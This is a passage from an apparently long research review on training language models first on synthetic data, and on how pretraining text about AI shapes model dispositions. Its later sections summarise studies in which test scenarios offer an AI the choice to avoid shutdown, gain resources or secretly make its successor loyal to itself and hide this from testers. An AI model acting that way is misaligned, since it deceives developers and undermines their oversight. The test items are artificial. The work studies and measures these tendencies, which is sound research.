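| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Brackets (k-Dyck) | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| General web text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Educational web text | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

Training first on the automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, and the models reached the baseline's final level 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. They still did about 5% better than models that Lee and colleagues trained first on educational web text, with ten times as many tokens in that phase. The largest gain was 8.6%, in a 400-million-weight model trained on web text. The evidence on scale is mixed, because the gain on web text was only 5.8% at 3 billion weights, but on educational web text it rose from 4% to 6% between 1.6 and 3 billion weights.

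Lee and colleagues suggest that a network learns mostly shallow, local patterns when it first trains on text, whereas every automaton sequence forces it to infer a rule. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports, however, that models progressively lose what they learned in the synthetic phase once text training begins.

The gains in reasoning were small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. With a single attempt it rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but didn't improve with one (15.4% before, 15.0% after). Programming scores did not reliably improve on the main test, although they rose on a second one.

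Which automata helped most depended on the text the model trained on next. Web text gained most from automata whose output compressed to more than 50% of its original size, and code gained most from those whose output compressed to between 30% and 40%. Web text itself compresses to between 60% and 70% of its size and code to 32%, so more complex text seems to benefit from more complex automata.

### Procedures and proofs

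Researchers have tried many other sources of structure. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) compares artificial grammars and cellular automata with music and protein sequences. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used the output of simple algorithms that do things such as sort a list, reverse it or remove its duplicates.

The researchers first trained tiny, two-layer transformers to see which exercises improved which skills. One test measured context recall: the model reads 30 pairs of markers and values, then one of the markers again, and has to produce its value. Accuracy rose from about 10% to 98% after training on k-Dyck. This makes sense because closing a bracket in k-Dyck also requires looking up an earlier token. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens within the best training sequences. They chose tiny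 models so that the tasks would not be too easy, and a larger network might learn such recall without this training.

A network can also learn things from meaningless data that hinder later learning, even though the data contain nothing false or objectionable. In a test of addition with the digits reversed, training first on Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training first on the Set exercise lowered it to 45%.

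Larger models needed very little synthetic data to benefit. After training on 2.1 million tokens of it, they reached the baseline's loss with 55% of the original web text or 67% of the original code. For mathematics, they reached it with 86% of the original data after 10.4 million synthetic tokens. Jiang and colleagues also saw improvements in models with up to 1.3 billion weights, and the benefits remained after fine-tuning on specific tasks.

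Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used formal proofs in *Logic Before Language*. They collected 247 patterns of inference, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and P. A program starts from a conclusion and works backwards to premises that would establish it. For example, it can start from "Q or P" and arrive at three premises: "G implies Q", "F implies P", and "G or F". The model has to predict the next step of the proof from the premises, the steps so far and the goal. The program also renames the symbols at random so that the model can't rely on particular letters.

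Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of these proofs and then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with models that started on brackets, algorithmic exercises or directly on text. On 17 tasks testing skills such as word formation and reading comprehension, the final scores were 87.4% after proofs, 80.3% after brackets, 77.3% with text alone and 76.8% after algorithmic exercises. The model that began with proofs reached 80% with 36 billion fewer text tokens than the one trained only on text.

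This result is weaker because each main score comes from a single training run, and because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%, which would exclude any task on which only the ordinary model did well. The proof and bracket models both reached a final perplexity of 11.07, compared with 11.18 for training on text alone. If the task scores hold up, two models can predict text equally well overall and still differ clearly in particular skills.

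### Where the benefit sits in the network

A transformer has multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers as well as attention layers. The MLP layers process each position separately, and many researchers believe they store much of a model's factual knowledge.

Lee and colleagues tested which weights carry the benefit of training on cellular automata by resetting some of them to random values after the synthetic phase, then pretraining on text as usual. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most, for both web text and code. Keeping the MLP weights made no real difference for code and hurt performance on web text, perhaps because those weights held statistics specific to the automata.

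They also looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Linda Park", such a head can help the model predict "Park" the next time it reads "Linda". Models trained on automata had 22 times as many induction heads as untrained networks. Networks also form induction heads when trained on ordinary text, so the automata probably gave the models an early start on a mechanism they would have acquired anyway.

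Better-scaled initial weights explain little of these gains, although they explained much of what Wu and colleagues saw. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test in a 400-million-weight model. Perplexity was 17.83 without a synthetic phase and 16.32 with one. Starting from random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones gave 17.77, about 4% of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, and accuracy on their algorithmic tests fell sharply. Initial scale probably mattered more for Wu and colleagues because they fine-tuned small networks directly on fairly small datasets, rather than training them on billions of tokens of text.

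The evidence for attention is less consistent than the evidence for learned structure in general. Jiang and colleagues transferred either the attention layers or the MLP layers and reset the rest. Transferring the attention layers worked better for most of the algorithmic tasks and for pure code. In the recall test, a model that had trained on Set scored 19% when it kept all its weights and 89% when it kept only the attention layers. But for natural language, transferring the MLP layers worked better. Models that kept only those layers needed 42% of the original web text to match the baseline, compared with 55% for models that kept all their weights.

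This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding that MLP weights were harmful for web text. The two groups used different synthetic data and models of very different sizes, and no experiment has shown which difference explains the conflict. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) agrees with Lee and colleagues, attributing the benefit of training first on music to attention weights.

Lee and colleagues suggest that attention learns general ways of tracking dependencies and inferring rules, while MLP layers store patterns specific to a domain. If so, most content would be in the MLP layers, and a developer could train attention on clean synthetic data before exposing the model to any human opinions. The reset tests support this only indirectly, because they show where a network keeps what it learned from data without content. Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that MLP layers hold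 some useful structure. A disposition may not belong to one kind of layer either. To deceive someone in a story, a model has to represent a deceitful character and track who knows what, which would probably involve both kinds.

### What the researchers measured

| Study | First-phase data | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Jurafsky | Music, code, paired numbers | Perplexity on Spanish |
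| Chiang and Lee | Artificial strings | Six English tasks, two tests for shortcuts |
| Wu and colleagues | Symbol exercises | Summarising, parsing, reading, code translation, chemistry |
| Hu and colleagues | Brackets and copying | Loss, grammar, recall of word lists |
| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | Perplexity, learning speed, mathematics, programming, mixed reasoning |
| Jiang and colleagues | Output of algorithms | Context recall, arithmetic, sorting, loss, language tasks, programming, common sense |
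| Cheng and colleagues | Logical proofs | Perplexity, grammar, 17 language tasks, performance after removing weights |

None of these studies reports results on values, social bias or safety behaviour. Yamaguchi and colleagues use a broader set of tests, but these cover grammar, retrieval, reading, science and common sense. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) also examines competence, in this case how well models cope with noisy training text.

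Lee and colleagues came closest to measuring bias. One of the 11 tasks in their version of BigBench-Lite is a short form of BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. They report only the average over all the tasks, so the effect on stereotypes is unknown. They had also fine-tuned the models on training examples from the same collection, which would make a separate BBQ score hard to interpret. They sought an alternative to text partly because it contains human biases. But their models later train on billions of tokens of ordinary text, and nothing in the experiment would prevent them from learning its biases.

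Chiang and Lee's test for shortcuts comes closest to measuring a tendency. They fine-tuned models to judge whether a sentence answers a question. A model can do fairly well at this by answering yes whenever the two share many words. To test for this shortcut, they gave the models the same question twice, so the right answer was always no. The model pretrained on English got 65% right, while the one pretrained on nested pairs got 1%, even though it had scored 79% on the normal version of the task. The model pretrained on Kannada got 9%, and one with no pretraining got almost everything wrong. The artificial data therefore didn't create the preference for the shortcut. It improved the model's normal score without giving it the knowledge of English that might have steered it away from the shortcut.

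Researchers could test dispositions directly by training one set of models on synthetic data first, then pretraining that set and a second one on identical text, including the same stories about AI. They could then test both sets on scenarios like those of Tice and colleagues. If the two sets made different choices, early training on structure would have changed what the models learned from the same content. Each set would need several random seeds, because runs of the same recipe can also differ by chance.

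## Repeat tests at matched compute and larger scale

Chance differences between runs already cast doubt on some of the results about competence. The 33% saving in training tokens that Hu and colleagues reported for a billion-weight model comes from a single run. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiments in six European languages, with three sizes of model, two tokenizers and four bracket languages. They trained every combination with three random seeds and measured

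saving = 1 − (synthetic tokens + text tokens needed to match the baseline's final loss) / (baseline's text tokens)

A model that never matched the baseline got a negative figure.

The smallest models were tested on 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and brackets. Training on brackets first helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for 6, and had mixed results for the other 22. English did best, with consistent savings in 7 of its 8 combinations. Results were no more consistent for larger models. One of the largest, trained on English after nested brackets of 128 types, had savings of 18%, −19% and 21% with the three seeds.

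The savings also depended on the tokenizer. 15 of the 24 combinations gave consistent savings with the tokenizer from Meta's Llama 3 models, but only 5 did with the one from Google's Gemma 3. With the Llama tokenizer, 128-type nested brackets helped in every run in all six languages. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into separate digits, so one bracket could become several tokens. If such a detail can remove the benefit, bracket training isn't a dependable way to speed up language learning in general. But these models saw only about 655 million tokens of text, far less than developers would normally use for models of their size.

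### A better start for the baseline

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, published in October 2026 by Alexander Stern and three colleagues, gives a reason to doubt the gains from cellular automata. In Lee and colleagues' code, the random starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 in the word embeddings and 0.02 in the body of the network.

Stern and colleagues used that code to train a 400-million-weight model on about 9 billion tokens of web text. With the original settings, training on automata before text lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Lee and colleagues had reported 8.6% for a similar model, and Stern and colleagues attribute the difference to details the original paper left unspecified. Stern and colleagues then reduced the standard deviation of the embeddings to 0.02. This lowered the perplexity of the model trained only on text by 9.0%, a larger reduction than the automata phase had produced.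 After this change, models with and without the automata phase did equally well.

One possible reason is that each transformer layer adds its output to the embedding. If the embeddings start out fifty times larger, they may outweigh the layers' outputs early in training, and a synthetic phase could help by strengthening the layers first. Stern and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not look for the best amount of automaton data under the new settings, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out that such data could help a well-initialised model.

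Lee and colleagues concluded that the benefits were "not fragile artifacts of initialization" because they found gains at every model size and their largest model's lead in learning speed grew over 98 billion tokens of text. But a gain can persist across sizes if the models are all poorly initialized in the same way. Their control with rescaled random weights recovered only about 4% of the gain, but it probably did not detect this problem either, because they still drew new embeddings after the synthetic phase.

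In their favour, an equally long first phase on text did not help, although it began from the same poor start. This may be partly because earlier studies reset the optimiser between the two phases. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset made their own text control worse, so they trained it in one continuous run and recommend that others do the same.

### Extra synthetic data or less text

A synthetic phase can be added to a fixed amount of text or replace some of it. Most earlier gains came from adding the phase and comparing the result with a model that had none. Hu and colleagues also considered replacement, and called it compute-optimal in their setting because one bracket token saved more than one token of text.

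Stern and colleagues tested both arrangements. When the synthetic phase was an addition to the text, they trained models with 336 million weights on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text, and chose the best starting weights and amount of synthetic data for each method. Automata and k-Shuffle Dyck both improved on the best baseline at 50 and 100 million tokens, amounts of language that researchers have compared to what a person learns from. At 1 billion tokens, the advantage remained only in comparisons that used less suitable starting weights.

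At 1 billion tokens, the best settings nearly eliminated the synthetic phase. Its learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was about 3,000 times lower than the text phase's, and it used only 5 million tokens of brackets.

In a compute-matched comparison, every method gets the same total computation. If the budget is C and the synthetic phase gets a share α, it uses αC and leaves (1 − α)C for text. Stern and colleagues tried shares of 1%, 5% and sometimes 10%. They measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits that the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text:

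bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

Differences look smaller in loss than in perplexity. For example, cutting perplexity by 5.4%, from 20 to 18.9, lowers the loss by less than 2%.

With plenty of text available, the results for three budgets, in arithmetic operations, were:

| First phase | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Other web text, 1% | 0.9799 | 0.9232 | 0.8729 |
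| Cellular automata, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| Cellular automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |

The penalties are all below half a percent, but no synthetic phase beat text alone. No method's loss fell significantly faster than the baseline's as the budget grew, so the trend does not suggest an eventual advantage. In a longer test with an 881-million-weight model, using half a billion of the 50 billion training tokens for automata or brackets did not improve loss or the average score on 22 tasks.

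Synthetic data should be most useful when text runs out, so Stern and colleagues limited the models to 100 million distinct tokens of text, which the baseline could train on repeatedly. Every proportion of synthetic data still increased the loss. This is consistent with the gain they found at 100 million tokens when the synthetic phase was additional training, because synthetic data was better than no further training but worse than repeating the text.

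Text was not extremely scarce in this test, though. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the baseline had enough computation for only about three passes over the text, and Stern and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes were nearly as good as new text. Synthetic data might do better where developers have enough computation to reread their text until further passes barely help.

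There were a few exceptions in the task scores. At the smallest budget with plentiful text, the baseline scored 8.8% on the 22 tasks, after correction for guessing. Models trained first to recall the values of names scored up to 10.8%, and models trained first on computer code scored up to 10.4%. But models trained first on other web text reached 10.6%, so these gains aren't evidence that synthetic structure has a special benefit.

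### Do models forget the synthetic phase?

After a synthetic phase, researchers usually replace the model's vocabulary, so they can no longer test it on the synthetic data. Stern and colleagues gave some models a single vocabulary that covered both the first-phase data and web text. They spent the first 5% of compute training on automata, brackets or code, then switched to web text. The models began to get worse at predicting the first-phase data as soon as they switched.

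Other models had the same 5% of synthetic data mixed into every batch throughout training. They kept improving on the synthetic data and predicted web text slightly better than the models with a separate first phase, though the difference was not always significant and the researchers had not tuned the settings for these runs. Interleaving therefore prevents the forgetting, but nobody has yet shown that it makes synthetic data worth the computation.

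A model could get worse at predicting brackets and still keep the useful part of what it learned from them. Training no longer rewards it for giving bracket tokens a high probability, but its attention heads might still be good at finding earlier tokens. Stern and colleagues answer that models also forgot code, even though many of the words in code also appear in ordinary text. This is only partly convincing, because web text rarely requires predicting code, so a model might lose some of its ability to do so while keeping a more general skill it learned from code.

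Hu and colleagues' work on bracket heads suggests that some of the learned mechanisms survive. A more informative test would be to retrain the models briefly on brackets and see whether they learn them faster than models that never had a synthetic phase. Huang and colleagues found such faster relearning after reversing alignment training, which shows that some effect of training can remain after a measured score has returned to its old level.

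### Gains in larger models

Yamaguchi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion a month before Stern and colleagues. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens from each of four mixtures. One mixture contained only web text. The others were the published recipes for SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Marin, which add code and mathematics, and the Olmo 3 recipe also adds academic papers. The synthetic phase was 500 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck, or about a billion tokens.

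Of the 12 combinations of model size and mixture, 9 gained at least 0.6 percentage points on the average of ten tasks covering reading, science and common sense, with an average gain of 1.6 points among those nine. Two of the three exceptions used the Olmo 3 mixture, and it is unclear why. An equally long first phase on text from the same mixture had almost no effect, with average changes between −0.2 and +0.4 points at the three sizes.

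Most of these results come from single runs, but the researchers repeated one important case, the 3-billion-weight model on the Marin mixture. The gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so this result is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seed.

The gains also persisted in longer training. Yamaguchi and colleagues extended two of the 3-billion-weight runs to 100 billion tokens and trained a 7-billion-weight model on 75.5 billion. The pre-pretrained model was ahead in all 14 comparisons. At 3 billion weights, its average lead was 1.0 points on web text and 1.3 on Marin. At 7 billion, it was 0.6. On Marin, the smaller pre-pretrained model scored 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, while its baseline scored 62.0% after 84 billion, so a billion tokens of brackets apparently reduced the text needed by at least 21 billion tokens.

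### Retrieval and grammar

Hu and colleagues attributed the benefit of brackets to their hierarchical structure, which sentences share. In their experiments, training first on formal languages improved grammatical judgement, while training first on web text did not. If hierarchy explains the benefit, grammar should improve along with the other scores in larger models.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested grammar with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is correct. Scores rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of size and mixture. But they fluctuated so much during training that the researchers counted only one of these gains as stable, meaning its average over the second half of training exceeded its standard deviation. Task scores showed a stable gain in 10 of the 12. In one of the longer runs, the model that had trained on brackets finished 15.5 points behind on grammar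 and 1.6 points ahead on the ten tasks.

A retrieval test gave more consistent results. The model reads a passage in which a list of nouns appears twice, and it predicts the second list better if it can look back at the first. Training on brackets improved this score in all 12 cases, and 7 of the improvements were stable. Among ordinary tasks, the largest and most consistent gains were also on those that depend on earlier text, such as LAMBADA, where the model has to predict a passage's last word.

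The researchers then compared four synthetic exercises in models with 3 billion weights. The figures are average changes over the four mixtures, and a lower loss is better.

| First phase | Ten tasks, points | Grammar, points | Loss in the list test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers for each pair | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
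| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The automata helped about as much as the brackets, even though they have no nested structure. The model must find the matching part of the previous grid to predict a cell's next state, just as it must find the opening bracket to close a pair. In Set, which removes repeats from a sequence, it only has to detect whether a token has already appeared. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful exercises train models to retrieve a particular earlier position.

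Riazhskykh and colleagues provide further evidence against a simple relationship with grammar. They expected crossing brackets to be more useful for languages in which grammatical links between words often cross, but they found no stable relationship.

The retrieval account is plausible but rests mostly on correlations. Set worsened results on every measure, but the scores of models trained on it swung widely between checkpoints, so unstable training may have been the cause. When Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the Marin case, the task scores improved with all three seeds, but the retrieval score improved with only two. A more direct test would be to disable the heads that perform retrieval and check whether the gain disappears.

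The benefit also depended on the later text. Raising the share of mathematics in Marin from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at about 2 points, which suggests that formal material in the mixture doesn't make a synthetic phase redundant. Removing all web text, which left only code and mathematics, cut the gain to 0.2 points. Perhaps retrieval learned from brackets becomes useful through training on ordinary prose. But the ten tasks are mostly ordinary prose, so they may be a poor test of improvement in a model trained on very little of it.

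### Why the conclusions differ

| | Stern and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 881 million weights | 7 billion weights |
| Most text | About 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Synthetic phase | Takes 1–10% of the budget from text in the matched tests | Adds about 1–5% to the text |
| Starting weights | Three schemes in the tests with extra computation | One scheme |
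| Other settings | Tuned for each method | The same for every method |
| Main measure | Validation loss | Average of ten tasks |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because Yamaguchi and colleagues do not claim a lower validation loss and Stern and colleagues do not claim that every skill stays the same. Cheng and colleagues had already found that models with equal perplexity could differ on particular tasks. But the difference in measures can't fully explain the disagreement, because six of Yamaguchi and colleagues' ten tasks are among the 22 on which Stern and colleagues found no overall gain in their longest runs.

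How the studies counted computation also explains only part of their disagreement. Adding the brackets to 21 billion tokens of text increases the computation by about 5%, which could account for some of the gain over a baseline without them. The extra computation doesn't explain why an equally long first phase on text achieved so little, or how a billion synthetic tokens could save 21 billion tokens of text. Model size may matter, since Stern and colleagues tested no models above a billion weights. But Yamaguchi and colleagues also found gains at 500 million and 1 billion weights, where the two studies overlap.

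The most likely remaining explanation is the quality of the baseline. Stern and colleagues tuned each method separately, although in their longest runs they could tune only the learning rates. Yamaguchi and colleagues used one set of starting weights and the same learning rate for models with and without brackets. Both could be right if a synthetic phase helps a model whose settings could be improved but does little for a better-tuned one. Repeating the 3-billion-weight experiments with several kinds of starting weights, and reporting both loss and task scores, would do much to settle the question.

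### From competence to disposition

Formal structure can therefore teach a network something useful for language. The evidence is strongest when text is scarce and the synthetic phase is added on top of the usual training on text. The most likely benefit is better use of earlier context. We don't yet know whether this still justifies the compute in a well-tuned large model.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no natural training data. One network writes short computer programs, and another learns to predict their output. The first earns a reward for programs that extend what the second has recently been learning. The researchers used text and DNA to choose some settings, but neither network trained on them. The second network's predictions of text, images and melodies still improved steadily with more computation. They improved much more slowly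 when the programs were drawn at random from the same programming language.

Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the network learns general patterns such as copying and recursion. They distinguish these from "contingent information", meaning the particular facts and symbols of a dataset. How human writing usually depicts AI behaviour is contingent information in this sense.

A gain in average loss is also almost no evidence about a disposition, because the relevant tokens are so rare. In the invented corpus from earlier, AI characters account for 0.1% of the tokens, and 60% of those characters behave badly. Suppose that one in a hundred of the AI-character tokens decides whether a character behaves well or badly. One model gives bad behaviour a probability of 60% at these points, and another, identical everywhere else, gives it 5%. The second model's loss is about 1.65 bits higher per decisive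 token, but only one token in 100,000 is decisive. At four bytes per token, its overall loss is higher by about 0.000004 bits per byte. The standard deviation between seeds in Stern and colleagues' baseline was at least 0.0002, about 50 times as much, so a very large difference in how the two models portray AI would be undetectable in their validation loss.

Better retrieval does not favour good or bad behaviour either. If an AI character promises on the first page of a story to report its mistakes, a model with better retrieval is more likely to write a last page consistent with that promise. Better retrieval also helps the model stay consistent with a character's earlier vow to deceive its makers.

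Early training on structure could still affect dispositions indirectly, for instance by making a model rely more on its prompt and less on its behavioural prior. Stern and colleagues found that some synthetic phases raised scores on particular tasks and lowered them on others without changing the average. A disposition could likewise shift unnoticed while the average stays the same.

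## Models pretrained from scratch with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed mainly in their text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model trained on the ordinary text. For another, the researchers filtered out most text about AI. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

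### The questions and the documents

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions based on published writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them bad. The bad action would help an AI system pursue almost any goal, for instance by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the model is designing its successor. The model can give the successor the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from testers.

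Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, including blog posts, podcast transcripts and the fictional forecast *AI 2027*. The other 1,503 came from a textbook. For each article question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faces a similar choice and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents included research papers, news reports, lectures and science fiction. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions, so they could use those questions to test whether an effect carried over to other scenarios.

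The keyword filter removed any document that mentioned, for example, HAL 9000, OpenAI or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". It was deliberately broad and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating documents from the rest.

They asked every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would pick the bad action 50% of the time. Before post-training, the rates of bad choices were:

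| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which was almost as large on the textbook questions. They also lowered the model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a separate personality test, but barely affected broader traits such as extraversion.

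Filtering produced a smaller improvement, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave somewhat worse, but this comparison has several weaknesses. The word list also matched text with little connection to AI, including a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The ordinary model started from an earlier project's checkpoint. It was also the most likely of the four models to choose an option by its position, which pulls its score towards 50%. On the personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

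Filtering also added little once good examples were present. A model trained with both filtering and good examples chose the bad action 4% of the time on each set of questions, compared with 9% and 6% for a model trained with good examples alone. Most of this difference disappeared after post-training.

### After post-training

All four models then had the same post-training, on about two million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tested them on the article questions with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The instruction was to be a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

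| Training text | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

With the system prompt, the model that had seen good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. An effect of pretraining content therefore survived about four billion tokens of example conversations. But the safety examples in post-training were mostly about users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, whereas the questions are about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the good-example model got slightly worse without a system prompt. The mismatch also means the experiment doesn't show what better-targeted post-training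 could do. The Allen Institute's own Olmo 3 assistant of similar size, whose recipe includes no such documents, scored 15% without a system prompt and 13% with one.

The model that had seen bad examples throughout training behaved better than the ordinary one. This may be because a model with more exposure to bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. Other researchers have found something similar with toxic text. But exposure alone can't be enough, because adding bad examples only late in training had the opposite effect. When Tice and colleagues added them only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens after it, the finished assistants chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model did (42% and 43% of the time respectively, with the system prompt).

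That model had already behaved strangely before post-training. Its rate of bad choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad examples in its data had not changed. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their setup. Since they trained each model only once, the result could also be a peculiarity of one run.

Good examples slightly reduced capability. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the examples appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only late. Most of the four-point drop came from two tests, one of school science and one of physical common sense. The model with bad examples throughout lost three points, so the drop probably isn't specific to descriptions of good behaviour.

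### Testing the frequency prediction

For the invented corpus described earlier, frequency matching predicted a rate of 5% after adding good examples and 96% after adding bad ones. The observed rate with good examples was 9%, fairly close to the prediction, but the rate with bad examples was 51%, far below it.

The invented corpus may simply have contained the wrong amount of text about AI. Suppose that passages in which an AI system faces a choice make up a share n of the real corpus, and that a model trained on it behaves badly at a rate r. If the researchers add a share s of synthetic documents, the predicted rates are:

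after good examples: r·n / (n + s)

after bad examples: (r·n + s) / (n + s)

No single value of n fits both results. With r = 45% and s = 1%, the first formula gives the observed 9% for good examples if n is 0.25%, but the second formula then predicts 89% for bad examples, compared with the observed 51%. The second formula gives 51% if n is about 8%, but the first then predicts that good examples would lower the rate only to 40%. The mismatch is worse on the textbook questions, where bad examples had no effect.

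The timing of the documents creates another problem for the prediction. These are the rates on the article questions before post-training:

| When the documents appeared | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 9% | 51% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 67% |
| Extra billion tokens at the end | 1% | 74% |

The late documents had more effect, even though the late models saw only about 500 million synthetic tokens and the others saw about 5.5 billion. If models matched frequencies over their whole training, the late documents should have had much less effect. Recent text evidently affects a model more than older text, and half of the text in the extra billion tokens at the end was synthetic.

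A model's behaviour therefore isn't just an average over the AI characters in its corpus, although that simple prediction is mostly right about the direction of the changes and roughly right about the effect of good examples.

### Why good examples had more effect

Part of the asymmetry comes from the odd run. When the bad examples appeared throughout training, they moved the rate only 11% of the way from 45% to 100%, while the good examples moved it 80% of the way from 45% to zero. In midtraining, the bad examples had a clear effect, moving the rate 40% of the way, but the good examples moved it 87% of the way, about twice as far.

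The remaining difference most plausibly arises because a model also learns how to behave from text that isn't about AI. The filtered model had seen very little text about AI and still chose the good action about 70% of the time. Ordinary writing about people usually presents honesty and staying within one's authority as proper conduct, and the questions make the proper answer easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 picked the bad action less than 1% of the time under the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. If so, the rest of the corpus already gives the model a tendency towards good actions, which good examples of AI behaviour would reinforce and bad examples would have to overcome.

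The formula already allows for the possibility that the web contains so many stories of treacherous AI that adding more makes little difference. That explanation would require the 8% figure, which can't explain the large effect of good examples. The experiment didn't test whether the model saw the AI systems in the bad examples as a different kind of character from the "AI assistant" in the test prompt.

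The good examples often describe an AI system that considers the bad action and rejects it. This probably helps the model recognise the temptation in a test question, but it is unlikely to explain the asymmetry, because the researchers designed the bad examples to include the AI system's reasons for rejecting the alternative too.

### How much the test can show

Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because their models were too small for realistic tasks. A model that picks the letter of the good action has predicted what an AI assistant would or should do in a briefly described situation. The questions don't test whether it would also act well during hours of work that gave it a real opportunity to misbehave.

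The similarity between the documents and the questions is a more serious limitation. The textbook questions had no documents of their own, so the trained models could not simply have memorised the answers. But a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both cover standard concerns about AI, such as deception and resistance to correction. A document about an AI system that reports a flaw in its oversight could easily help a trained model answer a textbook question about a slightly different flaw.

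Two other kinds of good example were much less effective than the documents based on the questions, which suggests that this similarity matters. One was about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. The other was about 350 million tokens of stories about a virtuous being with a newly invented name. Much of the text in the stories was plot and scenery, so they may also have contained too little about how an AI system should behave.

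The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned the four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining text gave consistently better results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines how far such training carries over.

### An assistant's comments on ordinary web pages

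Pretraining text can also show an assistant's values without any stories about AI. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Julian Minder and colleagues inserted an assistant's comments into existing documents. They first wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and personal autonomy. A language model then read the beginning of each selected document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing any relevant articles. For instance, if a page promoted a fraudulent investment, the reflection might explain what was deceptive about it.

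The researchers put a special marker before each reflection and later used the same marker to open the assistant's turn in conversations. They also prevented the model from using the reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so that it would continue the text as if the reflection weren't there. They added reflections to every document that an automatic classifier rated harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text, which together made up about 10% of documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and accounted for about 0.55% of the training data.

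Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and five with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens each.

| Version | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Vanilla | Ordinary text |
| Filtered | No learning from documents rated harmful |
| Early | Reflections throughout pretraining |
| Late | The same reflections, only in the final stage |
| Early and late | Reflections throughout, then again in the final stage |

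All versions then trained on the same 300,000 conversations. The language model that wrote the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers in these conversations, in the same style and with the same constitution.

### What the early reflections changed

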